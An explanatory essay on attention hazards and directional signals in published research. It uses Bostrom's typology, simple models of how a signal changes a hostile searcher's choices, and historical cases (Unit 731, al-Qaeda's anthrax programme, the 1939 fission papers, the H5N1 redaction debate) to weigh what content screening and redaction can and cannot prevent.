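# Attention hazards and directional signals in released AI research

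## What an attention hazard is

An attention hazard is the risk that people create when they draw attention to a potent idea or dataset, even one that is already known. For example, one research paper might give a procedure for doing something dangerous, including the quantities, the order of the steps, and the mistakes to avoid. Another might report only that such a procedure exists and works. Nobody could carry out the procedure from the second paper alone, but a reader who means harm and is unsure which of many schemes is worth the effort would have a much better idea of where to start.

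The obvious way to make the detailed paper safer is to cut the details, which leaves something very like the bare report. Biologists have long faced the problem of how much danger remains after such a cut, and AI researchers have faced it more recently. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe described AI researchers as already divided between those who wanted more restraint in disclosing code and results that could empower bad actors and those who wanted the field to be actively open. The central question here, which also underlies that dispute, is whether a check on content can stop a hazard that does not lie in the details.

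### Bostrom's six modes of transfer

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He leaves out false information because the ways it does harm are mostly obvious. He then sorts the hazards by six "modes" of transfer, the forms in which information travels.

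A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Someone with the blueprint can skip much of the work that went into it, unless the crucial pages are missing.

An idea hazard is a danger posed by a general idea, even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer requires". A reader without the skills to fill in the details gains little from the idea. Bostrom also counts demonstrating that something is possible as an idea hazard. Once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, every other country knows that such a bomb can work, which can make it more likely that somebody will try to build one and succeed.

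An attention hazard needs no new information at all. The ideas or data may sit in the open literature already, and pointing at them still adds risk. Bostrom's reason is that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task" in finding the one most likely to serve his goals. Anything that narrows the search helps him. If defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, he may conclude that viruses are a more promising field than conventional explosives or chemical weapons. This has an uncomfortable consequence for people who work on defence: the better they identify the greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an attacker. It also weakens a common excuse. An author who repeats a dangerous idea can't assume that the repetition is harmless because the idea was public, since each new discussion can make it more salient. Bostrom suggests the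 amount of "buzz" around an idea as one index of how much mileage there is in it. (He adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can advertise it too.)

The other three modes matter less here. A template hazard arises when people imitate an example they are shown, such as a bad role model. A signaling hazard arises when words or actions reveal something about the person responsible for them. For example, serious academics avoid some topics because working on them would make them look like cranks. An evocation hazard comes from how information is presented, since a vivid description of an event can trigger states of mind that a dry account would not.

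Bostrom catalogues information hazards but says he does not try to determine how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He concedes in his closing discussion that the best response to a hazard is in many cases to carry on as though it did not exist, and that society may still invest too little in gathering and spreading knowledge even after all the hazards are counted. He describes one policy of having outsiders help decide which fields to promote and which to impede, and another of near-total commitment to free inquiry, but does not choose between them. An author can therefore cite Bostrom to show that a kind of hazard exists, but needs other evidence to show how large it is in a given case.

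### Feasibility and salience

A "directional signal" is any public sign that a dangerous line of work is feasible or promising. This is a working term, not one of Bostrom's, and it is unrelated to his signaling hazard, which concerns what an action reveals about the sender. A directional signal can show that something is possible (feasibility), which is close to an idea hazard, and it can draw attention to something already known (salience), which is an attention hazard.

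Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a searcher has a list of 100 schemes and gives each a 2 per cent chance of working. A credible report that scheme 37 works changes its perceived feasibility, raising the searcher's estimate from 2 per cent to nearly 100. If commentators instead spend a month discussing scheme 37 and nobody learns anything new, the estimate stays at 2 per cent, but the scheme becomes more salient and moves from somewhere down the list to the top. A searcher who had never thought of scheme 37 would gain even more from the discussion, because it would add the scheme to the list.

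Real signals usually combine evidence of feasibility with emphasis. If the commentators are experts, the searcher may assume they have a reason to worry and raise the estimate to 5 or 10 per cent, which makes their emphasis weak evidence of feasibility. The distinction still matters because a reader can learn only once that something is feasible, while renewed emphasis can draw the same reader's attention again. "This was already public" is therefore a reasonable reply to a worry about feasibility but a weak one to a worry about salience.

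Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that how hazardous a piece of biological information is depends partly on who might misuse it. If the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, they probably already know an easily discovered fact or will soon find it, so sharing it widely adds little risk. If they are many and unskilled, the same fact may be one that most of them would never have found alone. This is a good reason for the quotation marks Bostrom puts around "known" in his definition of an attention hazard, since a fact that some people know may still be new to many who could misuse it.

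The natural measure of a directional signal is lead time, or how much sooner someone reaches a result because of the signal. Even a strong signal can give almost no lead time, because much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Someone who lacks that skill may know exactly which approach to pursue and still not reach the result.

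### Dual-use research

Research is dual-use when its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. That covers a great deal of science, so the United States government defined a narrower official category for the life sciences, dual-use research of concern. The 2012 definition, which the federal health-preparedness office ASPR reproduces in its *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, covered research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could "directly" misapply to pose a significant threat. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) changed "directly" to "with no, or only minor, modification".

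Both wordings include knowledge and information, so in principle they could cover an idea. In practice they fit best when a result is nearly ready to use. The bare report from the opening comparison is far from ready to use, because its reader must still work out the whole procedure.

The category ended on 20 July 2026, when the government replaced the 2024 policy with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The new policy is built around "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways. The term "information hazard" now appears among the possible "significant negative societal consequences" of such research, but the policy does not define it. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models and software, unless the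 work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Most AI research therefore falls outside the prohibition, regardless of what it may signal.

### What AI research releases

Released AI research may be a paper, code, a trained model, an evaluation result or an announcement. Its author may be a person or an AI agent, which is a system that carries out multi-step work with little supervision. Who produced it hardly matters to a searcher, as long as they believe what they read.

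The forms differ in how much detail they carry. People can run code and models, so much of the hazard can lie in the code or model itself. An announcement may contain no method and only signal a direction. Evaluation results, which record what a model can do in a test, are harder to classify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system, as opposed to just testing them, could be sensitive to share. That concern is about technique, but a score published without the method can still raise a concern about direction.

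*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of an attention hazard. The researchers gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments a set of difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, while others had only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers left out procedural detail and published aggregate results, but they still describe their paper as a potential "barrier-lowering" attention hazard, citing Bostrom for the term. They defend publication on the grounds that the biosecurity community needs early evidence to design safeguards in time. That may well be right, but it is an argument that the benefit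 outweighs the hazard. Leaving out the procedures does not reduce the hazard they name, because a novice learns from the headline figure alone that the barrier is lower than it looked.

### Screening, redaction and managed access

Content screening means checking the text, data or code of a research output for hazardous material before its release. Journal screening is the most familiar example. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes in *Governance of dual-use research* a September 2025 meeting where publishers and editors reviewed the approaches in use: author declarations, expert review, and ways to escalate difficult cases. They also discussed the problems caused by differing definitions of dual-use research. The WHO noted in its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of such work, and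 that journals screen voluntarily and unevenly. At a US National Academies workshop, Diggans drew a similar lesson from one paper's review and called for "more formal norms" on what counts as a significant information hazard.

When a screener finds something hazardous, the result can still be published with selected details removed, which is called redaction. For example, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, a 2026 study of how easily AI search can be manipulated, reports its measurements but withholds the operational templates for generating the manipulative content. It argues that would-be manipulators can already buy the know-how, while defenders lack the measurements.

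Biology has a longer record with redaction, including the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012, but a less famous case shows more clearly how redaction can withhold data while leaving an alarming claim public. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and with the journal's agreement they kept its genetic sequence out of the public databases. Lewis and colleagues recount that this also limited how many groups could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories later obtained strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. A false claim like this falls outside Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information, but it is still a directional signal because it may lead someone to pursue an approach that doesn't work.

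The same gap appears in a more systematic scheme from the Meselson Center at RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) adopts Bostrom's definition. Researchers using it assess at the outset whether a project is likely to discover unknown hazards, create new instances of known ones, or amplify existing ones. The last category can include attention hazards, which many checklists would miss. In the framework's hypothetical example, a study scores 3 out of 5 for likelihood and 2 out of 5 for consequence, and the recommendation is to publish the results without the methodology or the sensitive datasets. This is a sensible way to handle a data hazard, but if the study's hazard lay in amplifying an existing one, publishing the results would still do that.

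Managed access means giving withheld material only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Lewis and colleagues list this kind of verification among the options between openness and secrecy, and Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" for AI safety work. Managed access suits material that a custodian can hold back, such as a sequence, a dataset or model weights, but it is much less useful for a finding that the abstract has already revealed.

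Content screening can still detect a directional signal, because the statement that something works is part of the text and a careful screener will read it. Deciding how to handle it is harder. A screener can cut a sequence or a template and leave the finding intact, but when the finding is itself the hazard, cutting it leaves very little to publish.

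## How a signal changes what a hostile searcher does

A finding does harm only through what somebody does after reading it, so the size of the hazard depends on what that reader would have done without it. A simple model of search helps show this, though its numbers are invented and no real attacker works through a numbered list. The searcher has three separate problems, which are choosing an idea, deciding to act on it and carrying it out, and a directional signal helps much more with some of them than with others.

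### Narrowing the list

Suppose a searcher has a list of N avenues, exactly one of which works, and can find it only by trying them one at a time. With nothing to distinguish it, the working avenue is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so the expected number of trials is the average of the numbers from 1 to N, which is (N + 1)/2. With 100 avenues, that is 50.5 trials. If a signal narrows the list to 5, the expected number falls to 3. The signal saves the searcher 47.5 trials on average, even though it reveals nothing about how to carry out any of the five. This calculation illustrates Bostrom's point that drawing attention to a few potent ideas makes an adversary's search easier.

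A signal can help the searcher even if it is often wrong. Suppose the searcher tries the five suggested avenues first and moves on to the other 95 only if all five fail. When the shortlist contains the working avenue, the search takes 3 trials on average. When it doesn't, the search takes 53 on average, 5 on the shortlist and 48 on the rest. That is only 2.5 more than the average of 50.5 without a signal. A shortlist that is right half the time brings the average down to 28. The shortlist helps as long as it contains the working avenue more than 5 per cent of the time, which is how often five avenues picked at random would include it.

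The model overstates the signal's value in one respect, because it assumes that all the avenues look equally promising beforehand. Real searchers have hunches about which avenues to try first. If a searcher's hunches would have led to the working avenue on the third trial, even the clearest signal can save at most two trials.

### Deciding whether to try at all

Most people who could look for a way to do serious harm never start. In the simplest model of that decision, an attempt is worthwhile when p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success to the searcher and c is the value of what the searcher gives up by trying. If V = 100, c = 10 and p = 0.05, then p × V is only 5, so the searcher doesn't try. If a credible report raises p to 0.5, p × V rises to 50 and the searcher goes ahead.

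A hostile searcher starts an attempt only if their estimate p exceeds the threshold c/V, which here is 0.1. A report that raised the estimate from 0.02 to 0.08 would quadruple it without prompting an attempt, while one that raised it from 0.09 to 0.11 would prompt one. A reader who already put the chance at 0.2 would have been trying before the report came out. The same paper can therefore prompt one hostile reader to start without changing what almost all the others do, and an average over readers would hardly show the effect.

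Narrowing the list can also change whether the searcher starts at all. Suppose each trial takes 1 unit of effort and building the working version takes another 20. The expected total is 70.5 units with 100 avenues and 23 with 5. A searcher willing to spend up to 60 units on success would therefore start only with the shorter list.

Few searchers commit everything at the outset, though. In the earlier example with V = 100 and c = 10, the searcher could first spend 2 units to find out whether the avenue works, then decide whether to spend the 10. At p = 0.05 that option is worth 0.05 × (100 − 10) − 2 = 2.5 units, so the searcher who abstained before would now investigate. The threshold for investigating is only about p = 0.02. Weak signals can therefore start inquiries quite easily, and many of those inquiries will end when the searcher finds that the avenue fails or costs too much. In the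 historical cases below, the opening of a weapons programme may show only that somebody thought the idea worth investigating.

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, identify much the same variables without using algebra. They suggest that the likelihood of someone using an AI capability to cause significant harm depends on the awareness and attention of malicious actors, the skills and resources needed to deploy it, and whether the "return on investment" is high enough for adversaries to keep using it. The last condition implies that a signal might prompt someone to try a method once, but that they will repeat it only if the results justify the effort.

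### The cost of carrying it out

The search is only part of the work. If building takes 200 units, narrowing the list from 100 to 5 cuts the expected total from 250.5 to 203, or by 19 per cent. If building takes 20 units, the same narrowing cuts the total from 70.5 to 23, or by 67 per cent. The signal is equally informative in both cases, but it removes a much smaller share of the total when building takes more work.

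Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, two scholars of biological weapons, have raised the tacit-knowledge objection against the assumption that published science readily turns into weapons. They argue that people often pick up tacit knowledge from one another, and that a project also needs an organisation that keeps those people together. Lewis and colleagues cite Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) when they acknowledge that tacit knowledge may be an important barrier to misuse. If the objection is right, a paper that reveals only that something is possible leaves a hostile searcher with the harder part of the work still to do.

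The record of non-state groups suggests that having the idea for a weapon is not enough to build one. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna for the Combating Terrorism Center, points out that even the American and Soviet state programmes, with their remarkable multidisciplinary teams, ran into problems that ended whole lines of research. It also describes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in 1994 and 1995. Aum had the idea of an anthrax attack, as well as money, equipment and a legal status that shielded it from state interference, but when it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 it had only a harmless vaccine strain. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026) concludes that even terrorists with real scientific knowledge and considerable funds did not build true weapons of mass destruction, although they could cause panic with smaller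 attacks.

The objection is even stronger if skill affects the chance of success as well as the cost. In that case, p is the chance that the idea is sound multiplied by the chance that this particular searcher can carry it out. If a report raises the chance that the idea is sound from 0.1 to 1, p rises from 0.05 to 0.5 for a searcher with an even chance of carrying it out, as in the earlier example where the searcher went from abstaining to making an attempt. For a searcher with a 1-in-20 chance, p also rises tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05, but stays below the threshold of 0.1.

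However, the objection can weaken, partly because the percentage saved is not always the right measure. If each unit is a week of work, the narrowing saves 47.5 weeks whether building takes 20 weeks or 200. A searcher who would finish regardless finishes that much sooner, and a defender who needs a year to prepare a countermeasure will care about the weeks, not the percentage. Execution that takes a lot of work reduces the hazard mainly by keeping people from starting or by making them fail.

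The effort needed to carry out an attack also differs greatly between fields. Lewis and colleagues observe that only large, state-like actors can build nuclear weapons, even with perfect knowledge, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. For anything that runs on an ordinary computer, the effort of building it may be nearer to 20 than to 200, so an argument that biologists developed for laboratory work needs further evidence before it can be applied to most AI research.

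An idea can also become easier or cheaper to carry out over time. Lewis and colleagues advise authors to consider the future hazard of their information as well as the present one, for example when it depends on a technique that will soon be much cheaper. An idea that is safe to publish now because nobody can carry it out will still be public when somebody can. AI may also make this easier by supplying some of the missing expertise. The novice study by Zhang and colleagues is some evidence for this, although answering a problem on a screen is very different from making something work physically.

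A searcher decides whether to try based on how hard the task seems, and people who lack a skill often misjudge how much it matters. A public warning that something is easy to make leads readers to expect less difficulty but doesn't reduce the actual difficulty. The likely result is more attempts, most of which fail.

### Who gains most from a signal

Lewis and colleagues argue that publicity adds most to the risk when the likely misusers are many and unskilled. This holds for the idea taken by itself, but the people least able to think of an idea are usually also the least able to carry it out. Lewis and colleagues recognise this elsewhere in the same paper, noting that a piece of information can be dangerous in the hands of a rogue state and harmless in those of a would-be bioterrorist. The table combines both considerations for three invented searchers. In every row, the signal narrows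 the list to 5 avenues, and each trial uses 1 unit of resources.

| Searcher (illustration) | Avenues before the signal | Cost of building | Expected total before | Expected total after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in the field | 10 | 20 | 25.5 | 23 | 10% |
| Novice | 100 | 200 | 250.5 | 203 | 19% |
| Skilled outsider | 100 | 20 | 70.5 | 23 | 67% |

Suppose that each of them values success at 60 units. The expert would have tried without the signal, and the novice still doesn't try after it. The signal changes only the skilled outsider's decision. This is someone with the training, money or staff to carry the idea out who had not been looking in that direction, such as a competent scientist in a neighbouring field or an organisation that can hire one. On these numbers, novices become the main worry only when something lowers their building cost, and then there may be a great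 many of them.

The danger of a signal also depends on which piece of information it supplies. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which a piece is less hazardous the more of the other pieces remain unknown, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. They add that the hardest piece might be tacit knowledge rather than an experimental result. A directional signal is therefore most dangerous when finding the direction was the hard part and everything after it is routine. Lewis and colleagues also note that information can substitute for other resources, so a group short of money or time may gain more from a tip than its skill would suggest.

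### Japan and the Geneva Protocol

Writers on information hazards tend to cite the same few historical cases. These became famous because somebody acted, so they can't show how often hostile readers ignore a signal. They are still useful for checking whether anyone has behaved as the model predicts.

In June 1925 a conference in Geneva adopted a protocol banning the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods" in war. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a review article in a microbiology journal, recounts how the Japanese delegation's report on the agreement inspired an army doctor, Shiro Ishii. He argued that biological weapons must have significant potential, or nobody would have prohibited them. He studied what other nations were doing, concluded that Japan risked falling behind, and in 1932 won the army's support for a programme. It became Unit 731, which experimented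 on prisoners and spread disease in China.

If the story is accurate, the signal was almost purely directional, because the treaty contained no method. Ishii raised his estimate of p by looking at what other governments thought worth banning, and his survey of foreign work then gave the army a reason to care about the prize.

The evidence is thin, though, and the review cites no document for Ishii's reasoning. Lewis and colleagues give the episode half a sentence, citing a survey of weapons programmes by W. Seth Carus. They write that the public repudiation of these weapons "informed Japan" that Western powers thought them useful, which presents one officer's argument as a country's inference. *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, a page by the advocacy group Pacific Atrocities Education, also says the ban encouraged Ishii. But it adds that he toured Europe in 1928 collecting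 research and promoted bacteria as cheaper than conventional arms, so the treaty was at most one of his arguments.

Many other factors could also explain the programme. Historian Sheldon Harris's *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* describes Ishii as an ultranationalist who wanted to advance both his country and his own career. By 1926 he had become convinced that biological warfare was the weapon of the future and had joined several of the secret societies that influenced the army. He had powerful patrons, including a former army surgeon general and a war minister, and he served in an army that was becoming fixated on expansion. He became convinced within a year or so of the Protocol's signing, which fits the Protocol story but fits the other explanations equally well. Ishii was also a trained microbiologist, and Germany had already attempted biological sabotage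 in the First World War. In the table's terms, he was an expert who would probably have found the idea without help.

Ishii may also have read too much into the ban. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a history of the negotiations, examines why Poland insisted on adding bacteriological weapons to the text. A clause that one delegation pushed for is weaker evidence that a weapon is militarily promising than a considered judgement by the great powers would be. According to the 2025 review, the main belligerents had not set up formal biological weapons programmes during the First World War. Readers respond to what they think a signal means, and Ishii could hardly have known how the clause got there.

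The evidence supports, at most, the claim that the Protocol gave Ishii a good argument to put to his superiors, who had to pay for the work. Harris puts spending on human biological warfare research at about 90 million dollars a year in 1998 money, and the main site near Harbin employed some 3,000 people. Because the work was so expensive, Ishii needed patrons more than he needed an idea, and a foreign ban may have helped persuade people who could not judge the science.

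### Al-Qaeda and the American warnings

The al-Qaeda case has more direct evidence. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul from a seller who claimed they came from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif. The files included a message to Atif, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later Osama bin Laden's deputy and then his successor. In the message, which Pita and Gunaratna quote, al-Zawahiri wrote of biological and chemical weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", and said the enemy had done this by repeatedly voicing concern about how simple they were to produce. He and Atif started a programme the following month.

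Few sources on information hazards are as good as this message, in which a decision-maker explained himself privately to a colleague just before acting. He described an attention hazard almost in Bostrom's terms, twelve years before Bostrom published the definition. He also mentioned the supposed ease of production, which is a belief about how difficult execution would be. The message's provenance is imperfect because it depends on a seller's story, but its content fits what investigators later found at al-Qaeda sites near Kandahar.

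Lewis and colleagues go further than the message when they write that American concern over bioterrorism "prompted" al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. They cite Lawrence Wright's profile of al-Zawahiri in the *New Yorker* of September 2002, which may not be independent confirmation because it appeared nine months after the *Wall Street Journal* first reported on the computer files.

Other evidence puts al-Qaeda's interest earlier. Bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, and Pita and Gunaratna report that the structure al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s included a committee for such weapons. Harmouch (2026) therefore attributes the work to a longstanding ambition. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, dated the interest to Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If he was right, the signal was a demonstration by another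 terrorist group, and the American warnings came later.

It is also unclear which warning al-Zawahiri had in mind. It may have been a television appearance in November 1997, when William Cohen, the US defence secretary, held up a bag of sugar to illustrate the danger of anthrax. In Afghanistan, investigators allegedly found a photograph of him doing so. But al-Zawahiri wrote his message after reading most of a book on the subject, and he attached a list of further books and journal articles, so he had plenty of other sources.

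These accounts are easier to reconcile if the signal affected the choice of avenue and not the wish to do harm. Al-Qaeda's leaders already wanted a weapon of mass destruction, and for people who regard getting one as a duty, V is so large that they will almost certainly try something. The message suggests that public warnings moved one class of weapon up their list and made it look easy to produce, but not that they would have pursued nothing without those warnings.

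Al-Zawahiri understood the tacit-knowledge problem. In the same message, he called finding a specialist "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". The programme started with only 2,000 to 4,000 dollars. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, could not get the material he needed and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement had a bachelor's degree, and the invasion of October 2001 forced him to abandon his laboratory. *Study of Al-Qaeda and Islamic State's Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN) Weapons Programs* concludes that both groups failed to carry out large-scale attacks mainly because they lacked technical capability and had trouble acquiring materials.

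That is good evidence for the tacit-knowledge objection but not a clean test of it, because the programme ran for less than two and a half years before an invasion interrupted it. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further along than intelligence agencies had estimated, and nobody knows what a third scientist would have achieved.

### The fission papers of 1939

The 1939 case is the easiest to trace, because the signals were dated publications and the responses were letters. On 6 January, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence in a German journal that uranium atoms split. In March, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie reported that each split released several neutrons, which could split further atoms. According to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023), it was then clear that a chain reaction could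 release enormous amounts of energy.

Letters to the German authorities followed within weeks. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, informed the education ministry in April after his assistant Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on the subject. On 24 April Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg who advised the army on explosives, wrote to the army with his assistant Wilhelm Groth. They referred to the newest developments in nuclear physics, predicted an explosive far more powerful than any existing one, and said the first country to use it would have "an unsurpassable advantage", according to the English version on the blog Weapons and Warfare. This case directly links published research to an approach to a military, which the Japanese and al-Qaeda cases do not.

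The link does not show that secrecy would have prevented the approach. Fission was a German discovery. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, notes that physicists in Berlin read about it in the journal like everyone else and worked out the right interpretation within days. Without the Paris measurements, Germany would still have had capable physicists who knew exactly which question to ask next. They had few possibilities to check, and Joliot-Curie's work probably saved them months at most.

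Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had foreseen the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, tried to keep research on it secret. He first tried in Britain, with little success. According to a 1976 article in Physics Today, his colleagues there found scientific secrecy entirely alien, even those who felt most responsible for the consequences of their discoveries. He tried again in 1939, but the papers were published anyway. American journals began withholding fission research only in mid-1940, and a Soviet physicist later drew conclusions from their silence.

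Harteck may have written the letter to get research money. When an interviewer asked him about it in 1967, he answered that there was no support for pure science in Germany in those days: "The War Office had the money and so we went to them." Memories recalled decades after a lost war are often self-serving. But if he was telling the truth, the papers helped him argue for funding, much as the Geneva ban had helped Ishii. In both cases the person who understood the signal did not control the money, and a foreign publication or treaty could help him persuade those who did.

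Historians differ on how fast the army responded. Popp and de Klerk write that the head of army weapons research immediately told his staff to collect every publication on fission. Kant writes that the army seemed uninterested at first, collected information after Harteck's letter, and committed itself only in August. Harteck did not get a positive reply until 22 August. By then there had been another signal, a June review article by the physicist Siegfried Flügge that discussed whether nuclear energy could be put to technical use.

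Popp and de Klerk point out that the much-quoted prediction in Flügge's article, of an explosion like a volcanic eruption, concerned natural uranium, in which such an explosion is impossible. A mistaken claim thus helped draw attention to a real possibility. A simplified version of the article appeared in a national newspaper that August, but no Nazi leader took an interest in an atomic bomb until Albert Speer did in June 1942. The article may have prompted the army's specialists to act, but it apparently had no effect on politicians who could not assess it, which suggests that publicity alone is not enough to make people act.

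The army's response looks like the two-stage decision in the model, and it began by paying for an initial investigation. In December 1939 Werner Heisenberg reported that a bomb would need almost pure uranium-235, and separating it from ordinary uranium was an enormous technical task. The army came to believe it could not get a bomb during the war with the resources it had. The project employed fewer than a hundred people and cost about 10 million Reichsmarks, or 2 million dollars, roughly a thousandth of what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Popp and de Klerk argue that the scientists also held back deliberately, which historians have long disputed, but the cost of building a bomb explains much of the outcome on its own.

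The largest response to the fission papers came from the countries that feared Germany. Kant traces the American and Soviet bomb programmes to the worry that Germany would build the weapon first. The United States had the money and industry to build it, and did so in 1945.

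## The H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 an American advisory board asked journals to publish the findings of two bird flu papers but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. This was less drastic than Leo Szilard's proposal that physicists withhold their fission papers altogether. The board dropped the idea within four months, and the journals published both papers in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* calls this the most controversial case the board has examined. The case also shows unusually clearly what redaction can do, because the board recorded what it wanted to release, what it wanted to withhold, and why it changed its mind.

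### What the two teams found

H5N1 influenza devastates bird populations and occasionally infects people in close contact with them. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human infections, of which 340 (59 per cent) were fatal. Scientists disagreed about how well this figure reflected the true fatality rate. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* records Peter Palese's objection that it counted only severe hospital cases, and the reply from Osterholm and Kelley that antibody surveys supported fatality rates of 30 to 80 per cent. Scientists argued less about transmission. The virus did not spread readily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so.

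Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately set out to answer that question. Both teams had US government funding and used ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in influenza research. Murdock and Koepsell write in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (2014) that researchers at Erasmus had been considering such a study since the virus first appeared in 1997. Each team produced a modified virus that could pass between ferrets through the air.

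Fouchier announced his result at an influenza conference in Malta in September 2011. He called the experiment "stupid", its success "very bad news", and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Murdock and Koepsell write that the media "had a field day". Reporters soon learned that he had sent *Science* a paper with the full details, and well-known biosecurity experts objected in the headlines that followed.

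According to the chronology in *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the board did not review the papers until October. By then Fouchier had publicly reported in Malta that his laboratory, a respected one, had made H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, so the board could protect only the method.

### The advice of December 2011

The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts, after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Its members hold security clearances but can only give advice. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that in December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that *Science* and *Nature* cut key parts of the two manuscripts and supply those parts only to researchers who needed them. The authors and journals agreed, but *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written plan for getting the missing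 material to all responsible scientists who asked for it.

The papers showed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and they showed how. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes how the board had weighed both points the previous autumn. The board considered the conclusion significant because whether the virus could adapt in this way had been uncertain, and the answer meant that H5N1 posed a threat of a future pandemic. It worried that the specific findings would enable other people to make such a virus, so it recommended redaction to deliver "the critical information about the H5N1 potential for pandemic spread" while withholding what someone could misuse directly.

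The board therefore counted the conclusion as the benefit of publishing and meant to release it. This was reasonable, because a health ministry deciding whether to stockpile vaccine needs to know that the threat is real and has little use for a protocol. But a hostile searcher can also learn from the conclusion, and redaction can't hide it from the searcher without also hiding it from the ministry.

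How much this matters depends on the searcher, as a small extension of the earlier model shows. Knowing the conclusion makes the idea look more likely to be sound, and knowing the method makes the searcher more likely to be able to carry it out. The chance of success is again the product of these two probabilities. The numbers below are invented, not estimates for H5N1. Before publication, the idea looks 20 per cent likely to be sound, and a searcher attempts it only if the overall chance of success is above 10 per cent.

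| Searcher (illustration) | Chance of carrying it out, without and with the method | Before publication | Conclusion only | Conclusion and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 2%, 15% | 0.4% | 2% | 15% |
| Well-equipped laboratory | 30%, 40% | 6% | 30% | 40% |

Redaction stops the small group, which needs the method to cross the threshold, but not the laboratory, because the conclusion alone raises its figure from 6 to 30 per cent. Redaction might still be worthwhile, since most laboratories that could do this work have strong reasons not to, but it protects least against the people most able to cause harm.

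### The moratorium and the meeting in Geneva

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended their work as safe and important but wanted time for a public discussion. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that they kept extending the pause and ended it only after a year. Ron Atlas, a biologist who had co-written an influential report on dual-use research, told Holtcamp that one of the public discussions, a meeting in New York, was as hostile as any he could recall.

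The WHO held its own meeting in Geneva that February, which ended with 22 scientists and public-health officials from 11 countries calling for full publication. The authors presented unpublished data there and clarified what their experiments had shown, then revised their manuscripts. The US government asked its board to review the papers again.

The board met on 29 and 30 March, read the new versions, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper, once he had made some scientific clarifications.

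### The test the board applied

The majority's leading reason was that the data were not "immediately enabling". The modified viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between ferrets, so the majority saw no near-term way to misuse the papers. Its members also thought the details had become more useful, because new evidence from the field suggested that knowing the specific mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose strains for vaccines. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information with public-health value, which could damage the cooperation that pandemic preparedness depends on.

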